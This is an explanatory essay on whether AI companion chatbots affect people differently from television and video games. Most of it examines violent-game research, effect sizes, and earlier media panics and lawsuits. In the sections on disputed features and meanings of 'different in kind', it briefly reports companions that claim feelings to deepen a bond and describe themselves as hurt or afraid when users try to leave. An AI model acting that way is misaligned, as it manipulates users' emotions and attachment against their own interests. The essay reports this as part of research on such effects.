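# Are AI companions different in kind from earlier media in their effects on people?

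## What is being compared, and how media effects are measured

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Companies sell some chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, for this purpose, but many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way. Researchers have long studied how television, films and video games affect their audiences, and they now study the effects of companions too. A media effect is a change in a person's thoughts, feelings or behaviour that comes from using a medium. Whether companions differ in kind from earlier media depends on how researchers measure these effects and on what "in kind" means.

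### Who uses AI companions

Lawmakers often define AI companions by how the products are designed and marketed. The glossary in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), defines a companion chatbot as one that its maker designs and markets for emotional support or social interaction. The commission nonetheless concludes that this distinction has little use in policy, because the risks come from the underlying language model and its design features, however the product is labeled. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a companion as any AI system that provides companionship to a user, whatever its designer intended.

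Surveys give a good reason to define AI companions by use rather than by product. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults in spring 2025, before a month-long trial. In the past year, 33% had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Of these users, 68% had used a general-purpose chatbot and only 5% a product designed for companionship, so a definition by product would have missed most of them. The sample matched the UK census on age, gender and race, but it came from a paid online panel, whose members may well use AI more than other people do. In a 2026 Pew survey cited by JCOTS, 14% of US adults used chatbots for companionship or emotional support.

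Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Among those who used AI, 39% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 48% of 16- to 17-year-olds had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. About nine in ten teenagers use AI, so this is roughly 35% and 44% of everyone in the two age groups. Most do it rarely. Among all AI users aged 9 to 17, 5% did so every day.

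Other surveys give very different numbers, mainly because their questions differ. In a survey from autumn 2025, *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that 12% of US teenagers had ever got emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and 16% had used one for casual conversation. "Emotional support" is narrower than "discussing your feelings". Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* is the source of the much-repeated figure that 72% of teenagers have used an AI companion, but only about one in three of the teenagers surveyed had used one for social interaction or relationships.

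Comparisons with older media also depend on how much time people spend with each. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), a typical US teenager spends about eight hours a day on screen media for entertainment. Teenagers who had used AI the day before the survey spent about an hour on it, including uses other than companionship. AI companions could therefore have a larger effect than television per hour of use but a smaller effect per teenager.

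### The features in dispute

A film plays the same way for every viewer. An AI companion has responsiveness, meaning that its output depends on what the user has just said or done. Video games have had this for decades, but they respond mostly to moves and button presses, while a companion responds to whatever the user types. Many companions also have personalization, meaning that the system bases its output on lasting information about the user, such as a stored summary of earlier conversations, or tailors it to the user's views and wishes.

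Media researchers speak of a parasocial relationship when someone feels close to a media figure who does not know they exist, as a viewer may with a newsreader. Whether the term fits chatbots is disputed. Kirk and colleagues apply it to them, but a chatbot, unlike a newsreader, replies to the user and may store personal details such as a sister's name. Some models also encourage a bond. Kirk and colleagues call an AI "relationship-seeking" when it acts as if it wanted a bond, for example by claiming feelings or disclosing more and more about "itself".

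### How large is an effect?

Researchers in this field nearly always express the strength of an effect or association as one of two effect sizes. The correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two measures move together. An r of 0 means they have no linear relation, and an r of 1 means they have a perfect linear relation in which both rise together. The standardized difference, d, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. If companion users average 0.5 SD higher than non-users on a loneliness scale, then d = 0.5.

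For two groups of equal size, one formula turns r into d:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

Researchers on violent video games disagree over a range of values that includes r = 0.06. For that value, the formula gives 0.12 / √0.9964, or about d = 0.12. Squaring r gives the share of the variance (the differences between people) associated with the thing under study, which here is 0.0036, or about 0.4%. If one picked a user and a non-user at random, the user would have the higher score about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

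The usual labels do not help much in judging whether an effect that small matters. The psychologist Jacob Cohen's rules of thumb class r = 0.30 as a medium correlation, but he called the cut-offs arbitrary, and the statistics guide *Benchmarks* puts typical effects in applied psychology between 0.20 and 0.30. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, call squaring r misleading. They argue that an r of 0.05, if the estimate is reliable, explains very little about any single event but may have real consequences before long as events accumulate.

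A small average effect can also matter when a product has many users. Suppose that 5% of non-users are lonely enough to need help, and that companions make every user lonelier by 0.12 SD. If loneliness scores are normally distributed, about 6.4% of users would be lonely enough to need help. The increase would be hard to notice in a classroom, but among ten million users it would mean about 140,000 more people in need of help.

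However, the sum assumes that the companion causes the shift, that the shift is the same for everybody, and that it lasts. People adapt, and *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* (2026) challenges the idea that small effects simply build up. *Not all effects are indispensable* warns against calling any small effect important without reasoning that others can check. It examines the 48 citations that Götz and colleagues (2021), who defend small effects, had received by early 2022. In 31 of them, the citing researchers were justifying the importance of an effect size, and none of the citing articles considered a counterargument. One remedy is for researchers to set a smallest effect of interest before the study and treat any result below it as too small to matter.

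### How researchers look for an effect

In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 45% of the young AI users who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. That difference is equivalent to a correlation of roughly r = 0.15, or d = 0.3, well above the 0.06 discussed earlier. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a link in the same direction from a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third of whom had used AI as a companion. However large the correlation, neither survey can show whether companions make young people lonely, lonely young people seek out companions, or something else, such as a move to a new school, leads to both.

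An experiment can show whether using a companion changes how lonely teenagers are. Researchers assign teenagers at random to use a companion or not, so the two groups start out alike on average. Any later gap in loneliness beyond what chance would produce comes from the companion. What the gap means depends on what the other group does. Knox and colleagues define harm as being worse off than in either of two alternatives, a world without the companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. An experiment with only one comparison group tests only one of these.

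A longitudinal study follows the same people over time without assigning them to use or avoid a companion. If teenagers who confide in a companion in March are lonelier by June than those who were equally lonely in March but didn't confide in one, the companion becomes a more plausible cause, though another factor could still explain the difference. The influence can also run both ways. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), the developmental psychologist Anne Maheux describes preliminary data suggesting that young people with worse mental health turn to chatbots and that the chatbots may then make things worse.

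Repeated measurement also lets researchers separate two comparisons that a single survey combines. There is a between-person difference if people who confide in companions a lot are lonelier than those who do not. A within-person effect is a change in one person when that person's own use changes, such as a girl being lonelier after weeks in which she talks to her companion more than usual. If lonely people simply use companions more, the between-person difference can be large even when the within-person effect is zero. Comparing the girl with herself rules out stable influences such as her temperament and family, but not a falling-out with friends that makes her lonelier and leads her to use the chatbot more in the same week.

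A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Ten small trials of companions and loneliness, each too noisy to trust, may together give a usable estimate. But flaws in the set of studies also affect the average. The best-known flaw is publication bias, which arises because journals publish positive results more often than null ones. Suppose companions raise loneliness by d = 0.12 and every trial has 100 people in each group. A trial of that size reaches conventional statistical significance only if its observed d is about 0.28 or more. If journals published only the trials that found a significant rise in loneliness, every published estimate, and therefore their average, would be more than double the true effect.

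A moderator is a feature of the medium, the user or the setting that makes an effect larger or smaller. If companions made teenagers with few friends lonelier but had no effect on other teenagers, number of friends would be a moderator. Statisticians call this an interaction and test for it by checking whether the effect differs between the groups. Finding a significant effect in one group but not in the other doesn't establish an interaction, because that can happen by chance when the two effects are the same.

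### Three meanings of "different in kind"

People who say that companions are different in kind may mean only that they have the same effects as earlier media, but much larger. Strictly this is a difference of degree, but a loneliness effect ten times that of television would justify treating companions as a separate problem. To show a difference that large, researchers would have to measure the same outcome over a similar period in similar people using either companions or an older medium, preferably assigned at random. Comparing a published figure for companions and loneliness with one for games and aggression shows very little, because the outcomes differ and publication bias may have inflated one figure more than the other.

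A more specific claim is that some feature earlier media lacked is a moderator, meaning that it changes the size of the effect. Researchers can test this by keeping the content the same and switching the feature on or off, as Kirk and colleagues did by giving some participants a chatbot with a memory and others one without. A two-group trial needs about 2,200 participants for a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.12, and detecting a difference of that size between two effects takes about four times as many. The claim can be true even if the effects are small. For example, the ability to reply might triple an effect from d = 0.04 to d = 0.12, which is still small. As of August 2026, JCOTS found little evidence that the design features of chatbots cause emotional harm at the population level.

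The strongest claim is that companions produce outcomes that earlier media could not produce at all. Knox and colleagues describe Replika users who feel guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting their account, sometimes after the chatbot has described itself as hurt or afraid. Television has no obvious parallel, but Knox and colleagues also recall the Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized digital pet of the 1990s that died if its owner neglected it, and the distress of children whose pets died. Testing the claim therefore requires a serious search for precedents and a description of the outcome precise enough that a precedent would count against the claim. Case reports can establish that an outcome occurs. To show that the companion caused it, and that the user would not have reached the same point some other way, researchers again need a comparison.

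There are three competing views of AI companions. The first is that they are the latest in a long line of media scares, and that the alarm will fade as better studies come in. The second is that a medium that replies, adapts to its user and forms a bond can affect people in ways that films and games could not. The third is that most users come to little harm and a few to serious harm, so the average effect, whatever its size, is the wrong thing to look at.

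## What violent-media research found, and why researchers still disagree

Psychologists have argued for more than forty years about whether violent video games make players more aggressive. This research is a useful baseline for AI companions because video games also respond to the user and many studies have examined the same outcome. Two meta-analyses of long-term studies, from opposite sides of the dispute, found associations of about 0.08 and 0.06 between violent games and later aggression. The two sides mostly disagree about whether the games are the cause and whether an effect that small matters.

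### The General Aggression Model

The usual theory behind this research is the General Aggression Model, which the psychologists Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman set out in 2002. They define aggression as any behavior meant to harm someone who wants to avoid the harm, so shoves and insults count. Violence covers only acts meant to cause serious physical harm.

Suppose a boy has just played a violent game when another boy bumps into him. In the model, his reaction depends on his personality and the situation, which includes both the bump and the game. These can raise his physiological arousal and prompt aggressive thoughts or feelings, and any of these changes can trigger an impulse to hit back. He need not be angry, according to *Anger, Aggression, and Violence*, an article from the International Society for Research on Aggression (ISRA). The more aroused he is, the more likely he is to act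 on the impulse, but he will usually hold back if he stops to think about the consequences. If he does hit back, the other boy may retaliate, and the process starts again.

The model also has a long-term part, in which each episode works as practice. A boy who plays violent games for years learns to expect hostility and respond with force, and violence upsets him less, which psychologists call desensitization. These habits become part of the personality he brings to the next encounter. Violent games should therefore cause a brief rise in aggression just after play and a gradual rise over months or years. Experiments mainly test for the brief rise, and longitudinal studies test for the gradual one.

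### Measuring aggression in the laboratory

Experimenters can't let participants hit each other, so they measure aggression with a safe substitute, most often the competitive reaction time task. *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior* (Elson, Mohseni and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which 84 people, most of them students, played the shooter Unreal Tournament 3 for 12 minutes. Half used a grenade launcher and saw gory deaths, while the other half fired tennis balls from a toy gun. Each participant then played 25 rounds of a reaction-time game, supposedly against someone in another laboratory. The winner of each round set the volume and length of a noise blast for the loser. There was no opponent, and a computer decided who won and how loud the blasts the participant heard were. The experimenters took louder and longer blasts from the participant as a sign of aggression.

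The original version of the task, from 1967, used electric shocks instead of noise. In another common test, participants decide how much hot sauce a stranger who dislikes spicy food must eat, and the experimenter weighs the portion.

Critics doubt that these tests measure an intention to harm. Participants in the noise task may be competing, or may hope that a loud blast will deter the opponent from sending one back. If the signal to react is a sound, a blast might also slow the opponent down. Participants face no disapproval for choosing a loud blast, often have no peaceful way to respond, and may guess what the experimenters expect. Many also seem to copy what they receive. In two of the three experiments that Elson and colleagues examined, the computer's settings in the previous round accounted for 32% to 41% of the variation in participants' settings. Such retaliation may well be aggressive,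 but because of it, two laboratories that use different noise patterns can get different scores from people who played the same video game.

There is also no standard way to turn 25 rounds of settings into a score. Some researchers used only the first round, before participants had received a blast to retaliate for. Others averaged the volume over all the rounds, counted only the loudest settings, or multiplied the volume by the duration or by the duration's logarithm or square root. In *Video Games and Aggressive Thoughts, Feelings, and Behavior in the Laboratory and in Life*, Anderson and Dill (2000) calculated four separate scores. According to Elson and colleagues, three of the four showed no significant difference between the violent and nonviolent games, but Anderson and Dill still described the findings as convergent.

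The result can depend on how researchers score aggression. Elson and colleagues applied 13 published scoring methods to the Unreal Tournament data, and two gave a significant effect. Participants who had played the gory version chose the loudest settings (8 to 10 on a ten-point scale) more often, which suggests that the game made them more aggressive. But they also chose the quietest settings (1 to 3) more often, which suggests the opposite. The extremes largely cancelled out, and average volume did not differ significantly. A researcher could have used the same data to report that violent games increase aggression, reduce it or have no effect. In a larger experiment with 214 participants, none of the 13 scores differed significantly.

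Testing many scores makes false positives more likely. If a game has no effect and a researcher tests 13 independent scores at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one will be significant is

1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49

The true figure for the noise task is lower because the scores overlap, but researchers can choose from far more than 13. *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* (2019) cites a review that found over 150 scoring methods, although the links between noise blasts and personality traits varied only slightly with the method. This is some reassurance that the scores have something in common, but it helps less with violent games, where the effect may be so small that a slight difference decides whether it is statistically significant.

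Defenders of the task see its flexibility as useful. *The competitive reaction time task* (2019) argues that different research questions call for different versions of the task and that there is little evidence of misuse. It also argues that researchers can increase confidence in their findings by preregistering their studies, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data.

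Better experiments have tended to find smaller effects. Violent and nonviolent games usually also differ in other ways, such as pace and difficulty, which makes the effect of violence hard to isolate. Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues, in *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio*, avoided this problem by modifying a single shooter game to make it violent or less violent, and hard or easy. They randomly assigned 275 male students to the versions, and an actor then provoked each student. They found no effect of violence or difficulty on how aggressively the students responded. However, an experiment of this size had at least a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect only if it was about d = 0.34 (r = 0.17) or larger, so the result is weak evidence against an effect half that size. *How Much Evidence Is p > .05?* makes the more general point that null results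 range from strong to very weak evidence that there is no effect.

Even a real effect in the laboratory might not last. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, suspect that most short-term effects are priming, meaning the game briefly makes aggressive ideas easier to call to mind. They had adults play the violent game Grand Theft Auto V every day for two months, and compared them with people who played The Sims 3 or no game. They found no significant increase in aggression.

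### What the meta-analyses found

The strongest claim that violent games cause aggression comes from *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010), a meta-analysis by Anderson and colleagues. It combined experiments, one-off surveys and longitudinal studies, and found effects of around r = 0.2 on aggression. The psychologist Rowell Huesmann welcomed it in a comment titled *Nailing the coffin shut on doubts that violent video games stimulate aggression*. Christopher Ferguson and John Kilburn disagreed in their comment, *Much Ado About Nothing*, pointing to earlier meta-analyses that focused on outcomes closer to serious aggression and found little evidence of a link.

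In 2017, Joseph Hilgard, Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder reanalyzed the experiments in the 2010 meta-analysis and found signs of publication bias. Larger experiments tended to find smaller effects on aggressive behavior, and suspiciously many results had p-values just below 0.05, the usual cut-off for significance. Anderson's team had reported that better experiments found larger effects. Hilgard and his colleagues found that keeping only the experiments the team had rated best removed nearly all the nonsignificant results, so the larger effects might come from stronger bias rather than better methods.

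The original estimate for short-term effects on behavior was r = 0.21. After correcting for bias, Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder put it at 0.15 at most and possibly as low as 0.02. One of their methods, which uses only the distribution of significant p-values, gave 0.08. An experiment needs about 140 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.21, but about 960 for an effect of 0.08. Four-fifths of the experiments that Anderson's team had rated best had fewer than 140.

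Kepes, Bushman and Anderson, in *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern* (2017), accepted that selective publication had damaged the evidence, but they used other corrections and concluded that the true effects were only modestly smaller than the published ones. How much bias remains depends on the correction, and no correction can recover what the missing studies found. The reanalysis by Hilgard and his co-authors covered only brief laboratory effects. They did not dispute that people who play more violent games are more aggressive on average, and they thought there were too few longitudinal studies to check for the same bias.

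In a 2015 resolution based on its own meta-analysis, the American Psychological Association (APA) linked violent games to aggression, but not to violent crime. *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association’s 2015 Task Force* (2020) describes an attempt to reproduce that analysis, which was difficult because some of the included studies did not seem to contain relevant data and many available studies had been left out. The new analysis found that violent games had a negligible relationship with aggressive behavior, small ones with aggressive thoughts and feelings, and a stronger one with desensitization. Weak methods and researchers' expectations seemed to have inflated the effects, especially in experiments.

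Long-term studies avoid the artificial tests of the laboratory. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018), in *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression Over Time*, combined 24 of them, with over 17,000 participants whose average ages ranged from 9 to 19. The studies measured violent game play, and then physical aggression between three months and four years later. For each study, Prescott and colleagues obtained the coefficient β from an equation of this form, with every variable in standard deviations:

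later aggression = β × earlier violent play + γ × earlier aggression + error

Aggressive children may choose violent games, so the equation includes a term for earlier aggression, and β compares children who were equally aggressive at the start. The average β was 0.106, so a child whose violent play was one SD above average would later score about a tenth of an SD higher on aggression than an equally aggressive child with average play. When Prescott and colleagues also included all the other control variables available in each study, β fell to 0.078, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.053 to 0.102. They found no evidence of publication bias.

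Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth...*, repeated the analysis with newer studies and a preregistered plan. They found an average effect of r = 0.059 (confidence interval 0.034 to 0.084) across 28 samples and about 21,000 young people. They too found no publication bias. The effect depended heavily on how researchers had measured aggression. It was 0.026 in the 17 samples with a standardized measure, which leaves researchers no room to change the scoring, and 0.113 in the other 11.

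They also gave each study one point for each of six good practices, such as having independent raters judge how violent the games were. The ten studies that scored three or more had an average effect of 0.012, which was not significantly different from zero. This is the best evidence that poor methods produce much of the association, but it is not decisive, because studies with better measures may also differ in whom they recruited and where. Ferguson, a prominent critic of claims about violent games, also helped choose the six practices and was the first author of the only two preregistered studies in the pool, both of which found no effect.

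The quality of measurement may also explain a finding about ethnicity. Prescott and colleagues found the largest effect among white participants and no significant effect among Hispanic ones. Jay Hull, one of the team, told *Scientific American* he suspects that a "warriorlike" strand in American culture encourages players to identify with aggressors. Drummond and colleagues point out that most of the Hispanic participants came from Laredo, Texas, where researchers had used a well-validated measure of aggression. If better measures give smaller effects, the difference between the groups doesn't need a cultural explanation.

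### One number, two conclusions

The intervals around 0.078 and 0.059 overlap, so the two meta-analyses do not really conflict over the size of the association, but their conclusions are very different. In Dartmouth's *Analysis Links Violent Video Games to Increased Aggression* (2018), Hull says violent play is clearly associated with later increases in physical aggression. Drummond and colleagues conclude that long-term studies do not support a meaningful link, and note that going from 0.078 to 0.059 cuts the share of variance explained by 43%. In absolute terms the drop is small, from 0.61% to 0.35%.

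Hull makes a similar effect size look larger by expressing it as a difference in risk. One of his earlier studies, described in Scientific American's *Do Violent Video Games Trigger Aggression?*, had an effect size of 0.083. Among children who had not been in trouble for fighting in the previous month, 4.8% of those who rarely played violent games had to see the principal for fighting over the next eight months, compared with 9% of those who played them often. Hull calls this almost double the risk. Ferguson says of the meta-analysis that Hull's team "don't find much" and only make it sound as if they do.

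An effect size of 0.083 is equivalent to explaining about 0.7% of the variance. If the games caused the whole difference, they would lead about one in 24 frequent players to get into trouble for fighting within eight months, which a school might reasonably care about. But the comparison does not establish that the games caused any of the difference, because frequent players may differ from the others in ways the researchers did not measure, such as how closely their parents supervise them.

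Drummond and colleagues set r = 0.10 in advance as the smallest effect they would treat as meaningful. One of the journal's reviewers wanted a threshold of about 0.04 and another about 0.2. With the lower threshold, the same average of 0.059 would have counted in favor of the theory. Drummond and colleagues argue for caution because flawed methods could easily produce an association below 0.10 even if the games had no effect. That is different from arguing that a real effect of that size would be too small to matter. Better measurement can show whether the effect is real, but researchers cannot judge whether it matters without knowing how much difference it makes to fights, injuries or other outcomes that people care about.

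Drummond and colleagues also found little support for the argument that small effects build up. Funder and Ozer had argued that even an r of 0.05 can matter over time if the estimate is reliable. Drummond and colleagues doubt that it is, and they found slightly smaller effects in studies that followed children for longer. The trend was so weak that they took it to mean that time made little difference either way. Prescott and colleagues had found that effects grew over longer periods, but only with a statistical model that assumes the true effect is the same in every study, which is hard to defend given how varied the results are.

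*The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* defends the link by arguing that some studies will miss the effect even if it is real, because it is typically not large. That is a fair explanation of individual null results, but it cannot explain why studies with standardized measures find smaller effects on average.

### Reanalyses of null results

Public data has not settled the dispute either. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein (2019) surveyed about 1,000 British 14- and 15-year-olds and asked a parent or carer about each teenager's aggressive behavior. They used official age ratings to judge how violent the teenagers' games were. A journal had reviewed and accepted their plan before they knew the results, so they could not choose the analysis with the most striking result. They found no association between violent games and aggression.

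*The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) reports that a reanalysis of the same data did find an association. It attributes the null result to poor measures of aggression and violent play, and to overcontrol, or adjusting for something that is part of the effect under study. For example, violent games might lead to fights by making teenagers more hostile in general. Comparing only equally hostile teenagers would then hide this effect. The reanalysis coded game violence in more detail and corrected the overcontrol.

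The criticisms may be right, but the reanalysis does not overturn the original study. The analysts already knew that the first analysis had found no link, so they lacked the safeguard of a plan made before the result was known. The data also comes from a single survey at one point in time, so a better analysis can find a correlation but cannot show whether violent games make teenagers aggressive or aggressive teenagers prefer violent games.

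A second dispute concerns data that can at least separate these possibilities in part. In a 2024 study, David Lacko, Hana Machackova and David Smahel followed Czech adolescents, starting at age 11, with surveys every six months for two years. They used a model that divides each score into three parts:

score = average for that survey + the child's usual difference from the average + the child's deviation at that time

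Researchers can compare children by their usual levels and estimate the within-person effect from each child's deviations from their own usual level. Lacko and his co-authors found no significant effect of violent games on aggression.

Teng and Bushman (2026), in *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects*, reanalyzed the data with a different measure of violent play and a simpler model. Children who played more violent games were more aggressive than other children, and this between-person association was strong. The within-person association was negative, however, so a child was if anything less aggressive when their play was more violent than usual. Violent play also predicted a later fall in cognitive empathy (understanding what others feel), which fits the General Aggression Model, but not in affective empathy (sharing those feelings).

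Teng and Bushman argue that the study caught children "mid-stream". If years of playing violent games had already made some of them more aggressive, the harm would appear as a stable difference between children, and further changes over two years might be small. But family life or temperament could equally explain stable differences.

Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026) published a reply in June, *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*. They argue that if harm had built up before the study, the link between games and desensitization should differ between older and younger participants, but neither team found a difference. The fall in empathy also disappeared when they required the effects to be the same at every interval, or when they controlled for aggression at the start.

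Much of the reply concerns how to score violent play. Each child had named up to three games, and the original study used the score of the most violent one. Averaging the scores can mislead, because a child who plays two very violent games (5 points each) and a mild one (1 point) averages 3.7, less than a child who plays a single game worth 4. But the maximum doesn't account for how much the child plays each game, which the surveys had not measured. Lacko and colleagues therefore tried several scores. Some individual results changed with the score, but none consistently supported the General Aggression Model. They also found unexplained errors in the averages that Teng and Bushman had used. For a child whose three games scored 2, 4 and 3, the average in the dataset was 4 instead of 3.

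Lacko and colleagues complain more broadly that the model's supporters can explain any result, so no evidence can count against the theory. Supporters treat a positive association as support, and when there is no effect within persons, they say the harm must have happened earlier. Teng and Bushman suggest that the negative association fits catharsis, the idea that acting out aggression releases it. Bushman had long rejected that idea, and it contradicts the model.

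This is a serious problem, but it comes as much from how researchers use the model as from the model itself. The claim that harm builds up in childhood and then levels off can be tested if its supporters say in advance at what age and after how much play this should happen. The model gives no age, amount of play or expected size of effect. Lacko and colleagues accept that one study cannot disprove the model. Because they took measurements six months apart, they could also have missed effects that last only hours.

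Another weakness of most of these studies is that they rely on people to report their own play. *Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect on Aggressive Affect* (Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues, 2022) instead used server records from the publishers of Apex Legends and Outriders, and analyzed 2,580 players over six weeks. Three times, two weeks apart, players rated from 1 to 7 how often they had felt angry in the previous two weeks. Playing more than usual had almost no effect on anger in the following two weeks. The largest standardized effect was −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.13.

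The records solve only one of the measurement problems. Anger is different from aggression, and in the General Aggression Model people can become aggressive without being angry. A single question is also a crude measure of anger. The players were adults with an average age of 33, about 90% of them were men, and many had played games for decades. Only 0.18% of invited Apex Legends players and 2.78% of invited Outriders players agreed to take part, and fewer than a quarter of the initial sample remained by the third survey. If people who find shooters relaxing were more willing to answer, the study would understate any harm. It also tested time spent on violent games rather than violence itself, since no one played a nonviolent version.

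### Errors that companion research could repeat

Companion research could easily adopt an outcome measure that, like the noise blast, is convenient but only loosely related to harm. A trial might ask users how lonely they feel right after a conversation. They could report feeling less lonely because the chatbot had comforted them for an hour, even if they saw less of their friends over the following months. A poor measure can inflate an effect as well as hide one. Researchers often assume it can only hide one, because random error weakens correlations, but in the violent-game studies the unstandardized measures of aggression went with larger effects.

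Chatbots also give researchers a lot of data and many ways to analyze it. They can measure companion use by minutes, messages, days of use or the number of personal disclosures, and compare each with loneliness, mood, sleep, self-esteem and time spent with friends. Those four measures and five outcomes allow 20 tests. Even if companions had no effect, one of the 20 would be significant on average. A researcher could report only that result as evidence of an effect, or only one of the others as evidence that companions are harmless.

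Time with friends shows how hard it is to choose the right controls. Teenagers with few friends may turn to companions because they are lonely. If researchers ignore this, they may blame the companion for loneliness that was already there. But companions may also take up time that teenagers would have spent with friends, in which case adjusting for time with friends would hide part of the harm. Time with friends can be a cause of companion use in March and a result of it by June, so it matters when researchers measure it. The violent-game reanalyses suggest that both sides will find plausible reasons to prefer the controls that suit them.

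Finally, researchers have not agreed how large an effect of companions would need to be to matter. Johannes and colleagues cite work by Ferguson and Moritz Heene suggesting that correlations of up to about 0.10 can arise between aggression and variables chosen because they should be unrelated to it. This is a reason to distrust small correlations from surveys, but not to dismiss an effect of the same size in a well-run randomized trial. A threshold for aggression also does not carry over to loneliness or suicidal thoughts, where a smaller effect might justify action. If a trial of companions finds r = 0.06 before researchers agree on what size matters, some will call the effect trivial and others will argue that it is important across millions of users.

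## The view that companions are the latest in a line of media scares

Violent games are one case in a longer history of alarm about new media. Some psychologists and commentators expect AI companions to repeat the pattern, in which weak early studies seem to confirm the alarm and better studies then find small effects or none. If they are right, researchers should assume that companions have small effects until strong evidence shows otherwise.

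### How media scares repeat

In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. She compared these children to alcoholics. Orben (2020) points out in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* that researchers later asked almost the same questions about comic books, television, video games and social media. Even the claim that a new medium differs from all earlier ones is old. In 1935 the director of the Child Study Association of America thought radio was worse than its predecessors because "no locks will keep this intruder out".

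Orben describes a cycle with four stages. People start to worry about a new technology, often linking it to an existing problem such as youth crime. Politicians gain support by taking a stand, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no theory that carries over from older media, so they start again with the crudest question, whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole. Their evidence comes too slowly to guide policy, and then a newer technology draws the public's attention away. In the 1950s, for example, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. His work helped bring in laws restricting comics, but youth aggression remained a problem, and a later scholar criticized his methods.

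Sociologists call such an episode a moral panic. Markey and Ferguson (2017), in *Teaching Us to Fear*, define it as a fear that greatly exceeds the actual threat. They argue that a panic distorts research because scientists get grants and publicity for alarming results, just as politicians gain votes and newspapers gain readers from them. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, whose perpetrators had played the shooter game Doom, the number of published articles on video games rose by nearly 300%. Markey and Ferguson contrast this with research on smoking and lung cancer, where the evidence built up first and a skeptical public slowly came to accept it.

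### Why the starting estimate should be small

Freethink's 2025 essay *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* applies this history to chatbots. It argues that poor early studies tend to support a panic, that policymakers then act on those studies, and that the fears about violent games and social media both turned out to be wrong. The essay accepts that chatbots may cause real problems for some young people, but argues that the research is too new for firm conclusions.

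The history matters most for how to read the first studies of companions. Suppose that past media effects average r = m and vary around that average with a standard deviation of s. A new study of companions then finds a correlation of x, with a standard error (its typical sampling error) of e. If both sources of uncertainty are normally distributed, the best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

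Suppose past effects average 0.05 and vary little, so s is also 0.05. A study of about 100 people, with a standard error of roughly 0.10, finds a correlation of 0.30 between companion use and loneliness. The formula gives 0.10, a third of the published figure, and publication bias would be a reason to reduce it further. If a study of 2,500 people found the same correlation, the standard error would be about 0.02 and the estimate would be 0.27. Researchers who start from a small estimate can therefore still find a large effect, but they need much better evidence than one small study.

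The result also depends on how closely we assume companions resemble older media. Someone who thinks companions might be very different should allow for a wider range of effects, which means a larger s. If s is 0.15 instead of 0.05, the small study gives an estimate of 0.22. So two people who agree on the history of media research can read the same new study and reach estimates that differ by a factor of two.

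### The earlier lawsuits

Freethink also lists four lawsuits that blamed media for a suicide. In 1985 the parents of 19-year-old John McCollum sued the singer Ozzy Osbourne over his song "Suicide Solution". In 1990 the band Judas Priest faced a suit over one young man's suicide and another's attempt, which the plaintiffs blamed on messages hidden in its music. A 2002 suit against the makers of the online fantasy game EverQuest followed the suicide of a 21-year-old man. In 2021 a father sued Netflix, alleging that the suicide themes in its series *13 Reasons Why* had caused his daughter's death.

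According to Freethink, lawsuits blaming songs, shows and games for suicides generally failed because courts held that the First Amendment protected these expressive works, and because the plaintiffs had difficulty showing that the work had caused the suicide.

The free-speech rulings have no bearing on the size of media effects, since the law can protect a song whether or not it does harm. The difficulty of proving causation in court is only slightly more informative. A suicide usually has several causes, and a court may be unable to isolate a song's part in it even if the song slightly raises the risk for everyone who hears it. Studies of many viewers are better evidence, and Freethink notes that researchers later found that watching *13 Reasons Why* did not predict youth suicide. Behavioral Scientist's *A History of Panic Over Entertainment Technology* is also skeptical of media scares,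 but it is more cautious about the research as a whole. It describes studies of fiction and suicide as messy, often flawed and inconsistent, and concludes that they cannot support claims of a link.

Chatbot makers may also find the free-speech defense harder to use. In the suit over the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI, Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds because she was not prepared to hold that a language model's output is speech. Freethink tends to side with the ruling's critics, but considers it an open question whether text produced without intent or belief deserves the same protection as human expression.

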